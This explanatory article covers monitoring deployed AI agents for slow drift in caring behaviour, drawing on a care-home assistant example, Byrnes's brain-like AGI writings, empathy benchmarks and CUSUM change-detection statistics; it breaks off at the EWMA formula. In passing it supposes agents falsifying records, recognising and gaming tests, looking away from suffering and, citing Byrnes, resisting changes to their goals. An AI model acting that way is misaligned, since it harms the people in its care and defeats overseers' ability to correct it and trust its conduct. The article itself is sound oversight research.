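# Repeated Probing of Deployed AI Agents to Detect Slow Drift in Caring Behaviour

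## What the probes look for, and why caring behaviour might change slowly

Repeated probing monitors an AI agent after its release. At regular intervals, the operator puts the agent in test situations where somebody needs help, records what it does, and compares the results with those of an earlier version. The method suits agents that keep learning or storing memories after release. Such an agent can pass every test at release and behave differently two years later, and if the change is gradual enough, no single test will show it.

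Suppose an assistant in a care home answers call bells, talks with residents at night, reminds them about medicines, orders supplies and writes the notes for the morning shift. It runs for two years without a reset, and in that time it learns which residents ring often, which nurses dislike being woken and how to finish the notes before six. Each month the manager has to judge whether the assistant still treats the residents as well as it did when the home approved it. The manager can't rely on complaints for this, because some residents have dementia and the worst failures may be omissions, such as a question the assistant used to ask and no longer does.

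### Conduct and motive

The probes measure caring behaviour as conduct that an observer can record. One kind is noticing a need, even an unstated one, as when a resident says she is fine but has left two meals untouched. Another is helping even when the task suffers, as when the assistant sits with a frightened man and its notes are late. A third is avoiding convenient but harmful shortcuts, such as recording a refused pill as taken. These behaviours can decline separately, so an assistant might still meet every spoken request after it has stopped noticing untouched meals.

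The motive behind the conduct is hard to establish, even in people. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson (2009) asked whether anyone ever helps with another person's welfare as the ultimate goal, or whether people always help for some benefit to themselves. His answer, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that concern for someone in need produces a real wish for that person's good. He and other researchers had by then spent 35 years on the question. A monthly check has to go ahead without such an answer about a machine, so it measures conduct. A steady score therefore does not prove a steady motive. If an assistant's sympathy faded but it still sought praise from the staff, its conduct might stay the same for as long as the staff were watching.

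Drift is a gradual, lasting change in behaviour. A sudden jump after a software update does not count, nor does ordinary variation between runs of the same agent. Drift can also make an agent more sympathetic, which is not always better, because an assistant too eager to comfort one resident may neglect the others.

### How a social drive could lose its effect

The most detailed account of how an agent could come to care less draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the institute Astera. His series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022) discusses "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical future artificial general intelligence that would learn and choose roughly as a human brain does.

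In *Two subsystems*, the third part of the series, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume, starts out knowing nothing and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It contains the innate drives, circuits that make pain bad, eating when hungry good, and, in most people, a friend's distress bad, by issuing rewards and punishments. Byrnes does not expect an AGI to have social drives by default. Its developers would have to find out how the human ones work and choose to build them in.

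The hardwired part cannot directly interpret the learned part's concepts, because no genome, and no programmer writing a reward function, could specify in advance the pattern of activity that stands for "the woman in room 14 has not eaten". In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes proposes "Thought Assessors", perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors that each learn to predict a single signal from the Steering Subsystem, using whatever thought is active. In one of his examples, the idea of kittens shivering in cold rain comes, through experience, to predict crying. Together the predictors give the hardwired circuits a scorecard in a fixed format. In the care home, the thought of a resident alone and afraid would raise a prediction of distress, the steering circuit would return a punishment, and a plan to go to her would score higher than a plan to carry on with the notes. After each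 episode, the actual signal corrects the predictors, and this continues throughout life. Byrnes says this is his current belief, not a consensus in neuroscience.

If this picture is right, a drive can stay exactly as its designers wrote it while its effect on behaviour shrinks, because events reach the drive through learned components. The predictors may stop flagging certain situations, or the agent may learn to avoid thinking about them.

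How quickly caring behaviour changes depends on what sustains it. Byrnes (2025) writes in *Social drives 1* that a learned desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* gives the example of a baby who likes hugs and so feels pleased at first when someone else gets one. Because the other person's hug brings the baby no reward, the mistaken pleasure soon disappears. Beren Millidge, whom Byrnes quotes at length, thinks that empathy does arise by default, since a brain that represents its own states and other people's in similar ways will value them in similar ways. If Byrnes is right, care that no reward supports would disappear quickly, and an operator could catch the loss with an early test. A slow decline is more likely where the reward still exists but fewer and fewer situations trigger it.

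Human brains seem to have some protection. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, proposes that people have a learned detector of other people that updates only when someone is physically present. It still responds to the thought of an absent person because it does not learn from that person's absence. An agent whose detector also updated when nobody was present might spend its nights on medication charts in an empty office and learn that thinking about residents does not predict meeting anyone.

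Designers could go further and freeze the learned reactions. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) describes problems with both freezing the reactions and letting them update. If they keep updating, new circumstances eventually produce training signals that no longer match what the designers intended. If they are frozen, the agent's understanding of the world keeps changing and the old reactions lose their meaning. Both options seem unacceptable to him at first glance, but if he has to choose, he leans towards continued updating, which is also how people live. He also says his plan still lacks test protocols.

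An agent might also resist such drift. If it has goals for the future, it has a reason to protect them, since a change in what it wants would defeat them. *Perils* compares such an agent to a man midway through a long disarmament project who refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. Byrnes considers this resistance a very strong default but not a certainty, and adds that an agent may be unable to prevent a change it doesn't want. A gradual loss of caring would be among the harder changes to prevent.

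### Three routes to decline

Habituation is the weakening of a response as its stimulus repeats, with recovery when a new stimulus appears. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* sketches a similar process, though Byrnes does not use the word. When a small child meets an unfamiliar adult, a hardwired circuit detects the adult. The child has not learned to predict that all is well, and so is afraid. The adult stays, plays, and does no harm, and the child's brain learns to predict calm. By the third meeting the child is not afraid, though another stranger would presumably trigger the fear again. Byrnes offers the sketch as practice in using his model and does not insist that it happens in humans.

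An assistant could habituate in the same way to a call bell at three in the morning. It hurries to the room and finds that the resident has dropped her glasses. After three hundred such nights, it has learned that the bell doesn't signal anything urgent, so it may respond too slowly on the night she falls. This learning is hard to judge because part of it is sensible, and nurses also learn which bells can wait. Habituation can also mislead testers. Because the response recovers with a new stimulus, a battery (the whole set of scenarios in one round) made up of fresh situations could produce excellent scores while the assistant ignores the one bell it has heard three hundred times.

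Compassion fatigue is withdrawal after long exposure to suffering. *Social drives 1* contains a mechanism for it. Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" for the pleasure of believing that a friend is happy and the displeasure of believing that a friend suffers. The displeasure ends if the suffering ends. It also ends if the belief does, and a system that learns from reward will find both exits. Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to start, and each has a plausible counterpart in the care home:

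- The agent does not think about the person. The assistant takes to checking stock at the hour when one resident usually cries.
- It thinks about her without registering her as a person. The notes begin to speak of "room 14".
- It comes to see her as an enemy, and the notes call her manipulative.
- It sees her as unimportant, so her calls move down the queue.
- It believes that she is doing well when she is not, and records her as "settled".

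None of these would necessarily look like cruelty in a log. The mechanism also suggests that the residents in the worst state would get the least attention. When an assistant can cure a discomfort, helping stops the punishment as well as looking away does. But help brings little visible relief for chronic pain or advanced dementia, so only looking away stops the punishment in those cases.

Byrnes is puzzled that anyone ever attends to a suffering friend. His explanation includes "Approval Reward" (the pleasure of being someone whom others admire for kindness), love, a general drive to be with other people, and anxiety that holds the attention against one's will. An agent that had Sympathy Reward without these other motives would be more prone than a human carer to turn away from suffering. Caring can also increase. In *Notes*, Byrnes describes people as constantly deciding, without quite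 knowing it, whether to empathise or shut someone out, and mentions people who start caring about bees after reading a blog post.

The third route is accumulated memory or context that crowds out care. It requires no social drive or brain-like design. An agent built on a language model with fixed weights can still write notes and read them back before it acts. After two years, the care-home assistant may hold thousands of entries about deliveries and deadlines but only a few about what frightens each resident. An entry such as "rings for company, no action needed" may have been true of a resident in March and still shape the assistant's plan in November, when he rings because his chest hurts. If the operator runs a copy with an empty memory and the earlier behaviour returns, the stored material is the likely cause.

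All three routes are hypotheses for AI agents. Habituation and compassion fatigue come from the study of animals and people, and even in people, measuring the size of any decline in empathy requires long-term studies. Byrnes's mechanism is a theory about machines that do not exist. It is a reasonable guess that memory crowds out care in existing machines.

### One round of probing

A probe is a single test of how the agent behaves towards someone in need. The live agent is the assistant in its current state, including everything it has learned and stored since release. The frozen copy is a version saved on the day the home approved the assistant. It no longer learns and is the baseline for comparison. Probing the live agent directly would leave it with memories of the test, so the operator probes a fork, a temporary duplicate of the live agent that is deleted afterwards.

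In a monthly round, the operator might make the fork, weights and memory included, and load the frozen copy beside it. Both go through the same forty scenarios in a simulated care home, with the same instructions and tools. They run each scenario five times, since the same agent may act differently from one run to the next. In one scenario, the assistant must finish an order before a deadline while a resident mentions in passing that her left hand has felt strange since lunch. The operator removes every sign of which version produced which record, shuffles the records and gives them to the scorer, a nurse or another AI model, who rates each from 0 to 10. For each scenario, the operator subtracts the frozen copy's average score from the fork's. The month's result is the average of these differences over all forty scenarios. The operator adds it to the chart of earlier months, applies an alarm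 rule fixed in advance, and deletes the fork.

The trend on the chart matters more than any single point. Suppose the assistant's score falls by 0.02 points a month, and chance alone moves the monthly result by about 0.2. The first month's loss is a tenth of the noise, so no manager would notice it. After twenty-four months the total loss is 0.48, more than twice the noise.

### Four explanations of a changed score

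Suppose now that the fork's own average has fallen from 7.4 to 6.9. A real loss of care is one possible cause among four.

| Explanation | How it might arise in the care home | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed | The assistant has learned to leave distressed residents to the day staff | The fall also appears on new probes, while the frozen copy scores as before |
| The probe wore out | Old test records found their way into the assistant's training data, and it now knows the scenario or recognises a test | New wordings of the same scenario give a different score |
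| The scorer changed | The nurse has grown stricter, or a supplier has updated the scoring model | The same scorer gives last year's records new marks |
| The surroundings changed | A new rule tells the assistant to call a nurse and not to lift anyone who has fallen | The frozen copy's score moves too once it has the same rule |

Comparing the live agent with the frozen copy accounts fairly well for changes in the scorer and the surroundings, because a stricter nurse marks both versions down and a new rule applies to both. The comparison can fail when the live agent has information that the frozen copy lacks. Suppose staff told the assistant in spring that one resident hates to be touched. Keeping its distance is then considerate, but the frozen copy, which reaches for her hand, may get the higher mark.

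A worn-out probe is harder to detect this way, because the frozen copy has never learned from the old tests. Familiarity with the scenarios can also raise an assistant's score. An assistant might gain 0.3 points from practice while losing 0.3 points over the same months because it pays less attention to the residents, and the manager's chart would stay flat.

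## Scenario tests of care

The monthly round in the care home uses forty written scenarios and a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers have built similar tests for language models, mostly to compare different models at a single date. These tests take three forms.

In a question test, evaluators ask the agent what it would do, or what someone else should do, in a situation such as a resident refusing her pills when the medication round is already late. In a conversation test, the agent talks at length with a simulated person in distress, whose lines come from a script or another model. In an interrupted-task test, the agent is working on a job with tools and a deadline when it comes across someone in need. Nobody asks it to help, and helping takes time away from the job.

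Questions are the easiest to run, because the agent can answer hundreds in an hour and a computer can mark a one-letter answer. Their weakness is that an agent can give a kind answer without giving anything up. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 language models 17 choices between a self-interested and a generous option, and also had them rate their own altruism on a 15-item scale. The models chose the generous option 65.6% of the time and rated themselves at 77.5% of the scale. Andric calls the difference overconfidence, but it is hard to interpret because one figure is a share of choices and the other is a degree of agreement with statements. The correlation between the two measures is more useful. It was 0.36, which could be chance with only 24 models, so a model's self-rating was at best a weak guide to its choices. The choices were also hypothetical,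 since each model advised an imaginary friend by answering A or B and nothing happened as a result.

### The Good Samaritan experiment

An experiment on people shows why interrupting a task can give a different result from asking a question. For *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) recruited students at Princeton Theological Seminary for what they described as a study of religious education and vocations. Each student read a passage and then walked to the next building to prepare and record a short talk on it. Some read the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass a wounded man and a Samaritan stops to help. The others read about jobs for seminary graduates. As each student set off, an assistant told him that he was late, that the staff next door were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way he passed a man slumped in a doorway,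 who coughed twice and groaned.

Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some help. Five of the eight with time to spare did so (63%), compared with ten of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and one of the ten who were late (10%). The groups were small, but the effect of hurry was statistically significant. The topic of the talk had no significant effect, although 53% of those about to speak on the parable helped, against 29% of the others. An experiment with 40 people could easily miss a real difference of that size, and Darley and Batson note that the result leaned towards an effect. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that hurry matters than that the topic doesn't.

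Darley and Batson's experiment shows that a person can have the right answer in mind and still walk past a man in a doorway. Most of the students would presumably have said that they would stop, especially with the parable in mind, but Darley and Batson did not ask them beforehand.

The interviews afterwards suggest two reasons why hurried students did not stop. Almost all of them recalled the man as possibly in need, but some had not realised this when they were near him. Others arrived anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop, because the experimenter was depending on them to be on time. Darley and Batson attribute such failures to "conflict, rather than callousness".

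A care-home assistant that is late with its notes might not register a resident's remark that her left hand feels strange, or it might register the remark and put the notes first. A test question removes both difficulties, because it points out the need and sets no competing job. An assistant that had begun to neglect residents when under pressure could therefore answer every question as well as its frozen copy. The experiment also suggests that when an interrupted task is repeated, the workload has to stay the same from month to month, because a slightly tighter deadline might change the score by more than a year of drift would.

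### Costly helping by AI agents

Recent tests have measured how much AI agents still help when helping means giving something up. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven settings, though the ones in need were other AI agents and not people. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed conversations in which one agent was abusing another, and could intervene or let the conversation continue. The prompt stated how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened. In three of the six conversations tested, Claude always intervened when that number was zero or one, but did so in only 68.3% of cases when it was ten, 48.3% when it was 30 and 18.3% when it was 200. In the other three, Claude intervened 80 to 100% of the time regardless of the number.

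Cassel and colleagues also ran a live interrupted task. A coding agent worked on its own assignment until a fixed cut-off and shared a forum with an agent that was failing at a mathematical proof. The coding agent could find out about the other agent only by reading the forum. In 100 sessions per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help in 29%, Kimi K3 in 12%, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 3% each, and Grok 4.3 in none.

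They then reduced the same situation to a single decision. Claude received one message from the struggling agent, learned that its own assignment would fill the remaining 12 minutes, and had two tools, one for replying and one for carrying on. When the message expressed high distress, Claude replied in 142 of 150 trials. In the live sessions, it addressed the struggling agent at all in 32% and offered comfort or praise in 15%. The comparison is rough because the live agents' posts varied instead of following the scripted wording. But the short version presents the agent with the message and an obvious way to respond, while in the live session the agent has to notice the need itself. Since noticing is one of the behaviours that might fade, a battery of only short decisions would miss part of what the care home wants to measure.

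*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 12 simulated healthcare tasks involving people in need, including registering emergency patients, tracking therapy in long-term rehabilitation and monitoring a sleep clinic overnight. Each model did every task five times, for 120 runs in total. The problems escalated over three stages, each combining a technical fault, news of the person concerned and a staffing or queue issue. From the lightest stage to the heaviest, the number of action plans that responded to someone's emotional or immediate need rose from 59 to 95 out of 120, and the number that checked on the person's condition rose from 6 to 49. All 120 plans at the heaviest stage called for human support, but only 62 made a concrete request to an identifiable role or team.

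This does not mean that the models became more caring under pressure, because the person's need grew along with the workload. The models also only wrote plans, so comforting a frightened patient took one sentence and delayed no other work. A care home needs a test that combines the best features of both studies, in which the person in need is human or convincingly simulated and the agent loses real progress on its task by helping.

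### Scoring a conversation on several dimensions

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o, and thousands of users protested that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this complaint by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

A clinical psychologist wrote the study's 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about AI companionship. Each has ten scripted user messages. The user describes a problem in the first three, presses for advice in the next two, and shows signs of attachment or dependence in the sixth and seventh. The last three introduce a new difficulty and end the conversation. Every model received the same messages and the same short instructions, and went through each scenario five times, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies in total. A language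 model then rated each reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, taking the earlier messages into account.

| Dimension | Weight in total | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 15% | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | 15% | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 10% | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | 30% | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
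| Advice safety | 20% | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | <0.001 |
| Boundary safety | 10% | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

The last column gives the probability of differences at least this large if the three models performed equally well. By that standard, empathy did not differ detectably. Crisis detection rose, as the later models were better at recognising someone in danger. Advice safety fell because they more readily gave advice that should come from a professional.

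The total shows almost none of this. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, better crisis detection added about 0.24 points, while losses in advice safety and reliability subtracted about 0.12. The result also depends on the weights. If Keeman and Keeman had weighted advice safety at 30% and crisis detection at 20%, the two models' totals would have differed by no more than 0.01 points. A care home that charted only a total could see no change while its assistant got better at spotting emergencies and worse at identifying when to call a nurse.

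Averaging over a whole conversation can also hide low scores in individual turns. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 on crisis detection over the conversation but only 3.6 in the second and third turns, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In another scenario, a lonely retired person becomes dependent on the AI, and GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 in the first turn to 4 in the eighth. These figures come from five runs per model, so they are less reliable than the overall averages.

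### How firm the empathy result is

Keeman and Keeman did not detect a change in empathy, but that does not establish their conclusion that empathy did not change. To show that two models are equally empathetic, researchers first have to state how large a difference would matter (an equivalence bound), then show that the true difference is smaller. Keeman and Keeman set no such bound. A rough calculation from the spread of their scores, treating the 70 conversations per model as independent, puts GPT-5-mini's empathy between 0.13 points below GPT-4o's and 0.33 above it. The study could therefore have missed a loss of 0.13 points, which would take more than six months to build up at the rate of decline imagined earlier for the care home, 0.02 points a month.

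Scores also differed detectably within the eight mental-health scenarios (p = 0.023), where GPT-4o scored 8.80 and the later models 8.92 and 8.91. This runs against the users' complaint, but it is one of several subgroup comparisons and doesn't prove much by itself.

The scores were also close to the top of the scale, with a median of 9 for all three models. Scores this high leave little room to show improvement. They can also hide the start of a decline, because an agent that could handle much harder scenarios may lose a good deal of its attentiveness before it fails an easy one. Crisis detection scores were high partly because every model started with a 10 in scenarios that began without a crisis.

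Another limit is that the three models are separate products of different sizes, so the study can't directly show how one agent changes with experience. The scoring tool, EmpathyC, belongs to a company that the first author founded, and the study has no human ratings to check it against. The tool may therefore have failed to detect what users found lacking in the new models. Scoring separate dimensions is still a good design for a test battery, even if the empathy result remains unsettled.

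### Scoring the change in the person

Another weakness of rating each reply is that a reply can sound kind and do nothing for the person. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) scores a conversation by how the state of a simulated person changes. One model plays the person, with a fixed personality, memories and needs. A second model, the judge, rates the person's starting state on three dimensions: feeling understood, feeling accepted and feeling able to act. At regular intervals, the judge marks progress and setbacks on each dimension and quotes the words that justify the mark. A third model controls the pace, for example by releasing one of the person's memories, and can end the conversation.

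The three ratings form a vector *P*, with zero as the point at which the person is at ease. The best direction for help is straight towards zero:

*v*\* = −*P* / ‖*P*‖

If the vector *v* stands for the effect of a reply on the three dimensions, its score is the part of that effect which points in the best direction:

Δ*E* = *v* · *v*\* = ‖*v*‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose a resident's husband has died and the judge puts her at (−3, −4, 0). She feels misunderstood and, even more, alone with her grief, but she needs no practical help. Her distance from zero is 5, so the best direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A reply that comforts her, with an effect of (0, 2, 0), scores 1.6. An equally strong reply about her paperwork, with an effect of (0, 0, 2), scores nothing.

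A conversation counts as a success if its accumulated score passes a threshold and either the person ends close to zero or the replies keep to the right direction throughout. The second condition matters in a care home because a resident with advanced dementia may stay distressed however well the assistant treats her.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score responds to substance. In 251 exchanges they kept the words the same but changed what the person needed, and the score fell in 72.5% of them. In another 98 they replaced the reply with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon, and the score fell in 81.6%. According to the paper's table of results, a model that judged the replies without written criteria marked the hollow ones down in only 25.5% of cases and on average rated them higher than the originals, although the text attributes the same figures to a score of intensity alone.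 Adding up the judge's marks without the vector formula caught 85.9% of the hollow replies, so the formula wasn't needed to detect them. The formula did help when the person's needs changed, since plain addition registered a fall in only 46.2% of those cases.

A simulated person reacts to what the agent says, which makes the conversation more realistic. But it also makes the fork and the frozen copy harder to compare, because their conversations differ after the first exchange. A script keeps the person's messages identical, but the person sometimes repeats a worry that the agent has just dealt with. An operator could use scripts for most conversations and a simulated person for a few, as long as the model playing the person also stays frozen.

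Neither method fully guards against help that takes over from the person being helped. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes a benchmark in which ten clinicians and clinical trainees scored five models' replies to real counselling conversations. They scored each reply on 20 attributes, such as whether it asks open questions or assumes too much, and highlighted the words behind each score. The models handled obvious danger signs well, but over longer conversations they gave more directions and asked fewer open questions. A care-home assistant might likewise become warmer while leaving residents fewer decisions to make, and a scale that measured only kindness would record this as an improvement.

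### Requirements for a repeatable battery

Scores on a monthly battery need room to fall and to rise. In Andric's pilot, which offered a selfish option, a generous one and a balanced one, every model chose the balanced option every time, so the test could not distinguish between them. In the distress test by Cassel and colleagues, Claude replied to almost none of the messages that expressed moderate distress or less and almost all of those that expressed more, so a small change in its readiness to help would hardly alter either reply rate. The reviewing task at a price of 30 works better because Claude intervened about half the time, so its score could move in either direction. The operator can adjust deadlines and the clarity of the need until the frozen copy scores near the middle, then hold them constant. A few easy scenarios are still worth including to catch severe failures.

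The operator should chart each dimension separately. For the care home, these include noticing a need, helping even when the work suffers, refusing harmful shortcuts, recognising emergencies and letting residents make their own decisions. If the manager also wants a total score, she should set the weights before the first round, or she may be tempted to choose weights that make the chart look steady.

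The scale needs right answers that people agree on, and these can be hard to find. Darley and Batson rated help from 0, for a student who failed to notice a possible need, to 5, for one who refused to leave the man or insisted on taking him elsewhere. Ten judges unfamiliar with the research ranked the six categories, and nine matched the intended order exactly. Yet the top category included students who would not leave when the man said he had taken his medicine and only needed rest. One of Andric's items has a comparable flaw. Respondents choose between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger, and swimming counts as the altruistic choice, although a weak swimmer may also need rescuing.

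Bai and colleagues avoided such judgements by recording only whether a behaviour appeared. Their method doesn't show whether the behaviour was appropriate, for example when a registration agent gave first-aid instructions. Before the first round, nurses, residents and relatives could rank the likely responses to each scenario, and the operator could drop any scenario on which they disagree. The ranking should include what the assistant knows about the resident, so that the assistant isn't marked down for keeping its distance from someone who hates to be touched.

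The scenarios have to be held out of the agent's training data, memory and ordinary work, so many existing tests can't be used directly. Keeman and Keeman have published their scripts, and Zhang and colleagues have published their character descriptions, so later models may train on them. Famous experiments are an even worse choice. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which covers 41,904 trials of classic psychology experiments on AI agents, found that some of the effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. An operator can borrow the structure of the Good Samaritan study, with its deadline and unannounced need, but should replace the man in the doorway with a new situation. Using several wordings of each scenario also helps to separate a change in the agent from the effect of a particular phrase.

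The scorer, whether a nurse or a model, has to stay the same. A supplier can withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so it is safer for the operator to use a scoring model whose weights it keeps on its own computers than one it accesses over the internet. The written criteria and the scorer's instructions also have to stay the same.

Finally, the operator should store every reply in full, along with the agent's actions, their times and the information it had, so that a later scorer can mark the old rounds again. Even a small change in the scoring rules can change the result. In their live sessions, Cassel and colleagues at first counted a comforting message only if both judges flagged it, and agents supported others of their own model 4.5 percentage points more often than they supported different models. When a flag from either judge was enough, the gap grew to about 11 points. They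 could compare the two rules because they had kept each judge's marks. A care home that kept only its monthly averages could not compare its old and new scoring when it replaced its scorer in the second year.

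## Statistical theory for noticing a slow change

Suppose the care home now runs 30 probes every week, and the scorer marks each answer as either caring or uncaring. Testing each week's answers against the baseline at the usual 5% level would raise too many false alarms over a year. Each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, which is reasonable for one test but not for 52. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with an unchanged assistant is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

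The manager could divide the 5% among the year's tests, allowing each about 0.1%. This controls the false alarms but makes each test likely to miss a real decline. If 10% of the assistant's answers are normally uncaring, she expects three uncaring answers a week, and the stricter rule raises an alarm only when there are ten or more. If the assistant fell from 90% caring to 80%, she would expect six a week, but ten or more would occur in only about 6% of weeks, so she would wait an average of 16 weeks for an alarm.

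Both versions are flawed because each test leaves out the results of earlier weeks. Six uncaring answers in each of five consecutive weeks are strong evidence of a change, but no single week triggers the rule. A gradual decline produces mostly this kind of evidence, so a monitor has to combine results across weeks.

### Average run length and detection delay

Most monitors will raise a false alarm if they run for long enough, so their designers control how often this happens. The average run length is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from the start of a real change to the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both, so getting faster warnings this way means accepting more false alarms.

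The statistician Gary Lorden developed the first minimax theory of this trade-off in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He fixed a minimum average run length and looked for the monitor with the shortest worst-case delay, since nobody knows when a change will come.

Theorists count both the detection delay and the gap between false alarms in observations, so an operator has to convert them into time. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a delay of 60 samples, which is two months for someone who samples daily and one second for a machine that takes 60 samples a second. If the care home ran twice as many probes each week, it would roughly halve the delay in weeks. It would also halve the time between false alarms, unless it raised the threshold.

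A monitor with an average run length of one year can still raise a false alarm within the first year. For many monitors the run lengths follow a roughly exponential distribution, so the chance of this is about 63%. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, stresses that a requirement on the average run length constrains only the mean of the distribution. A monitor that raised a false alarm on its first day half the time, and otherwise after two years, would still average about a year.

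### CUSUM, step by step

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, in 1954. The operator first chooses two rates, the normal one and one bad enough to fear. Here they are 90% and 80% caring answers. Every answer then adds to or subtracts from a running sum, depending on which of the two rates explains it better. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, and Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, both build on this method. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, examine what happens to it when the baseline moves. In the notation of Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, the rule is

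*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln[*p*₁(*X*ₜ) / *p*₀(*X*ₜ)])

where *X*ₜ is the latest answer, *p*₀ its probability at the normal rate and *p*₁ its probability at the feared rate. An uncaring answer has probability 0.2 at the feared rate and 0.1 at the normal one, so it adds ln 2 = 0.693. A caring answer has probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, so it subtracts 0.118. The sum never falls below zero.

| Probe | Answer | Change | Sum |
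|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caring | −0.118 | 0 |
| 2 | Uncaring | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Caring | −0.118 | 0.575 |
| 4 | Caring | −0.118 | 0.458 |
| 5 | Uncaring | +0.693 | 1.151 |
| 6 | Caring | −0.118 | 1.033 |

Without the floor at zero, a long period of normal behaviour would greatly delay the alarm for a later decline. At the normal rate, the average answer lowers the sum by 0.037, so a year of 1,560 probes would take it to about −57. A decline would then have to raise the sum back to zero before it could build toward an alarm.

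Shin and colleagues prove that raising an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold of ln *b* gives an average run length of at least *b* observations. Setting *b* to 1,560, the number of probes in a year, gives a threshold of ln 1,560 = 7.35. After a sudden fall to 80%, each answer raises the sum by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044. Dividing 7.35 by this figure gives an expected delay of about 166 probes, between five and six weeks.

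This division gives only a first estimate. An approximation that allows for random variation and the floor puts the delay nearer 150 probes. It also puts the average run length before a false alarm at about 56,000 probes, or 36 years, so the guarantee of one year is correct but very cautious. The strict weekly test, with its limit of ten uncaring answers, has a similar rate of false alarms but takes 16 weeks to detect a change that CUSUM detects in five.

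A manager who would accept one false alarm a year could lower the threshold to about 3.9, which would cut the delay to about 70 probes. But this threshold assumes that the answers are independent and the baseline is accurate. If the assistant's normal rate is really 88%, a chart tuned for one false alarm a year will give one roughly every four months. Measuring the baseline to within two points takes about 900 answers. The operator can get these from the frozen copy before monitoring starts, instead of waiting 30 weeks.

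### How much each probe can tell

The division used above, of the threshold by the average gain per probe, is Lorden's lower limit on the delay:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / *D*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence from one observation after the change. It is 0.044 in the example. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long run lengths, so a chart with a threshold of 3.9 and the same nominal run length of a year can detect the change in fewer than 166 probes.

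The delay in the formula also depends on the choice of scenarios. Suppose care weakens enough to lower the score on easy scenarios from 90% to 80%, and the score on harder ones from 50% to 31%, which is the same change in log-odds. Each harder probe would then supply 0.076 units of evidence, and the estimated delay would fall from 166 probes to 97. This is a statistical reason to adjust scenarios until the frozen copy scores near 50%.

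Itkin measured how far real detectors fall short of the limit when the change is a language model starting to make things up and the observations are its tokens (words and word fragments). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit was a delay of about 1.3 tokens. His best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. The shortfall came mainly from the score given to each token, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. Adding up scores over time contributed only about a quarter of the improvement over a simple detector. For a care home, this suggests that better probes and a better scorer may speed up detection more than a more refined chart would.

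### When the decline is gradual

All the delays so far are for an assistant whose share of caring answers drops to 80% in one step. If its share of uncaring answers instead starts at 10% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, it would take 50 weeks to reach 20%.

The CUSUM designed for 80% has a negative average change per answer until more than 14.5% of answers are uncaring, around week 23. Until then, its expected path stays at zero, so it retains none of the evidence from those first months. The path then climbs, slowly at first, and reaches 7.35 near week 40, when 18% of answers are uncaring.

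Most alarms come before the sum's average path reaches the threshold, because a chance run of uncaring answers can push the sum over early. By an approximate calculation, about half of all charts would raise an alarm by week 29, when uncaring answers would have risen from 10% to about 16%. One chart in ten would take longer than 40 weeks, so a manager should not count on an alarm by week 29.

One remedy is to design the test for a smaller change. With a feared rate of 85%, an uncaring answer adds 0.405 to the running score and a caring one subtracts 0.057. The score's average path now turns upwards in week 12 and crosses the same threshold near week 35. However, the test responds more slowly to large changes, and the simple estimate for detecting a sudden fall to 80% rises from 166 probes to 208.

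An exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, takes another approach. It plots an average in which older weeks gradually lose their influence:

*Z*ₜ = λ*Y*ₜ + (1 − λ)*Z*ₜ₋₁

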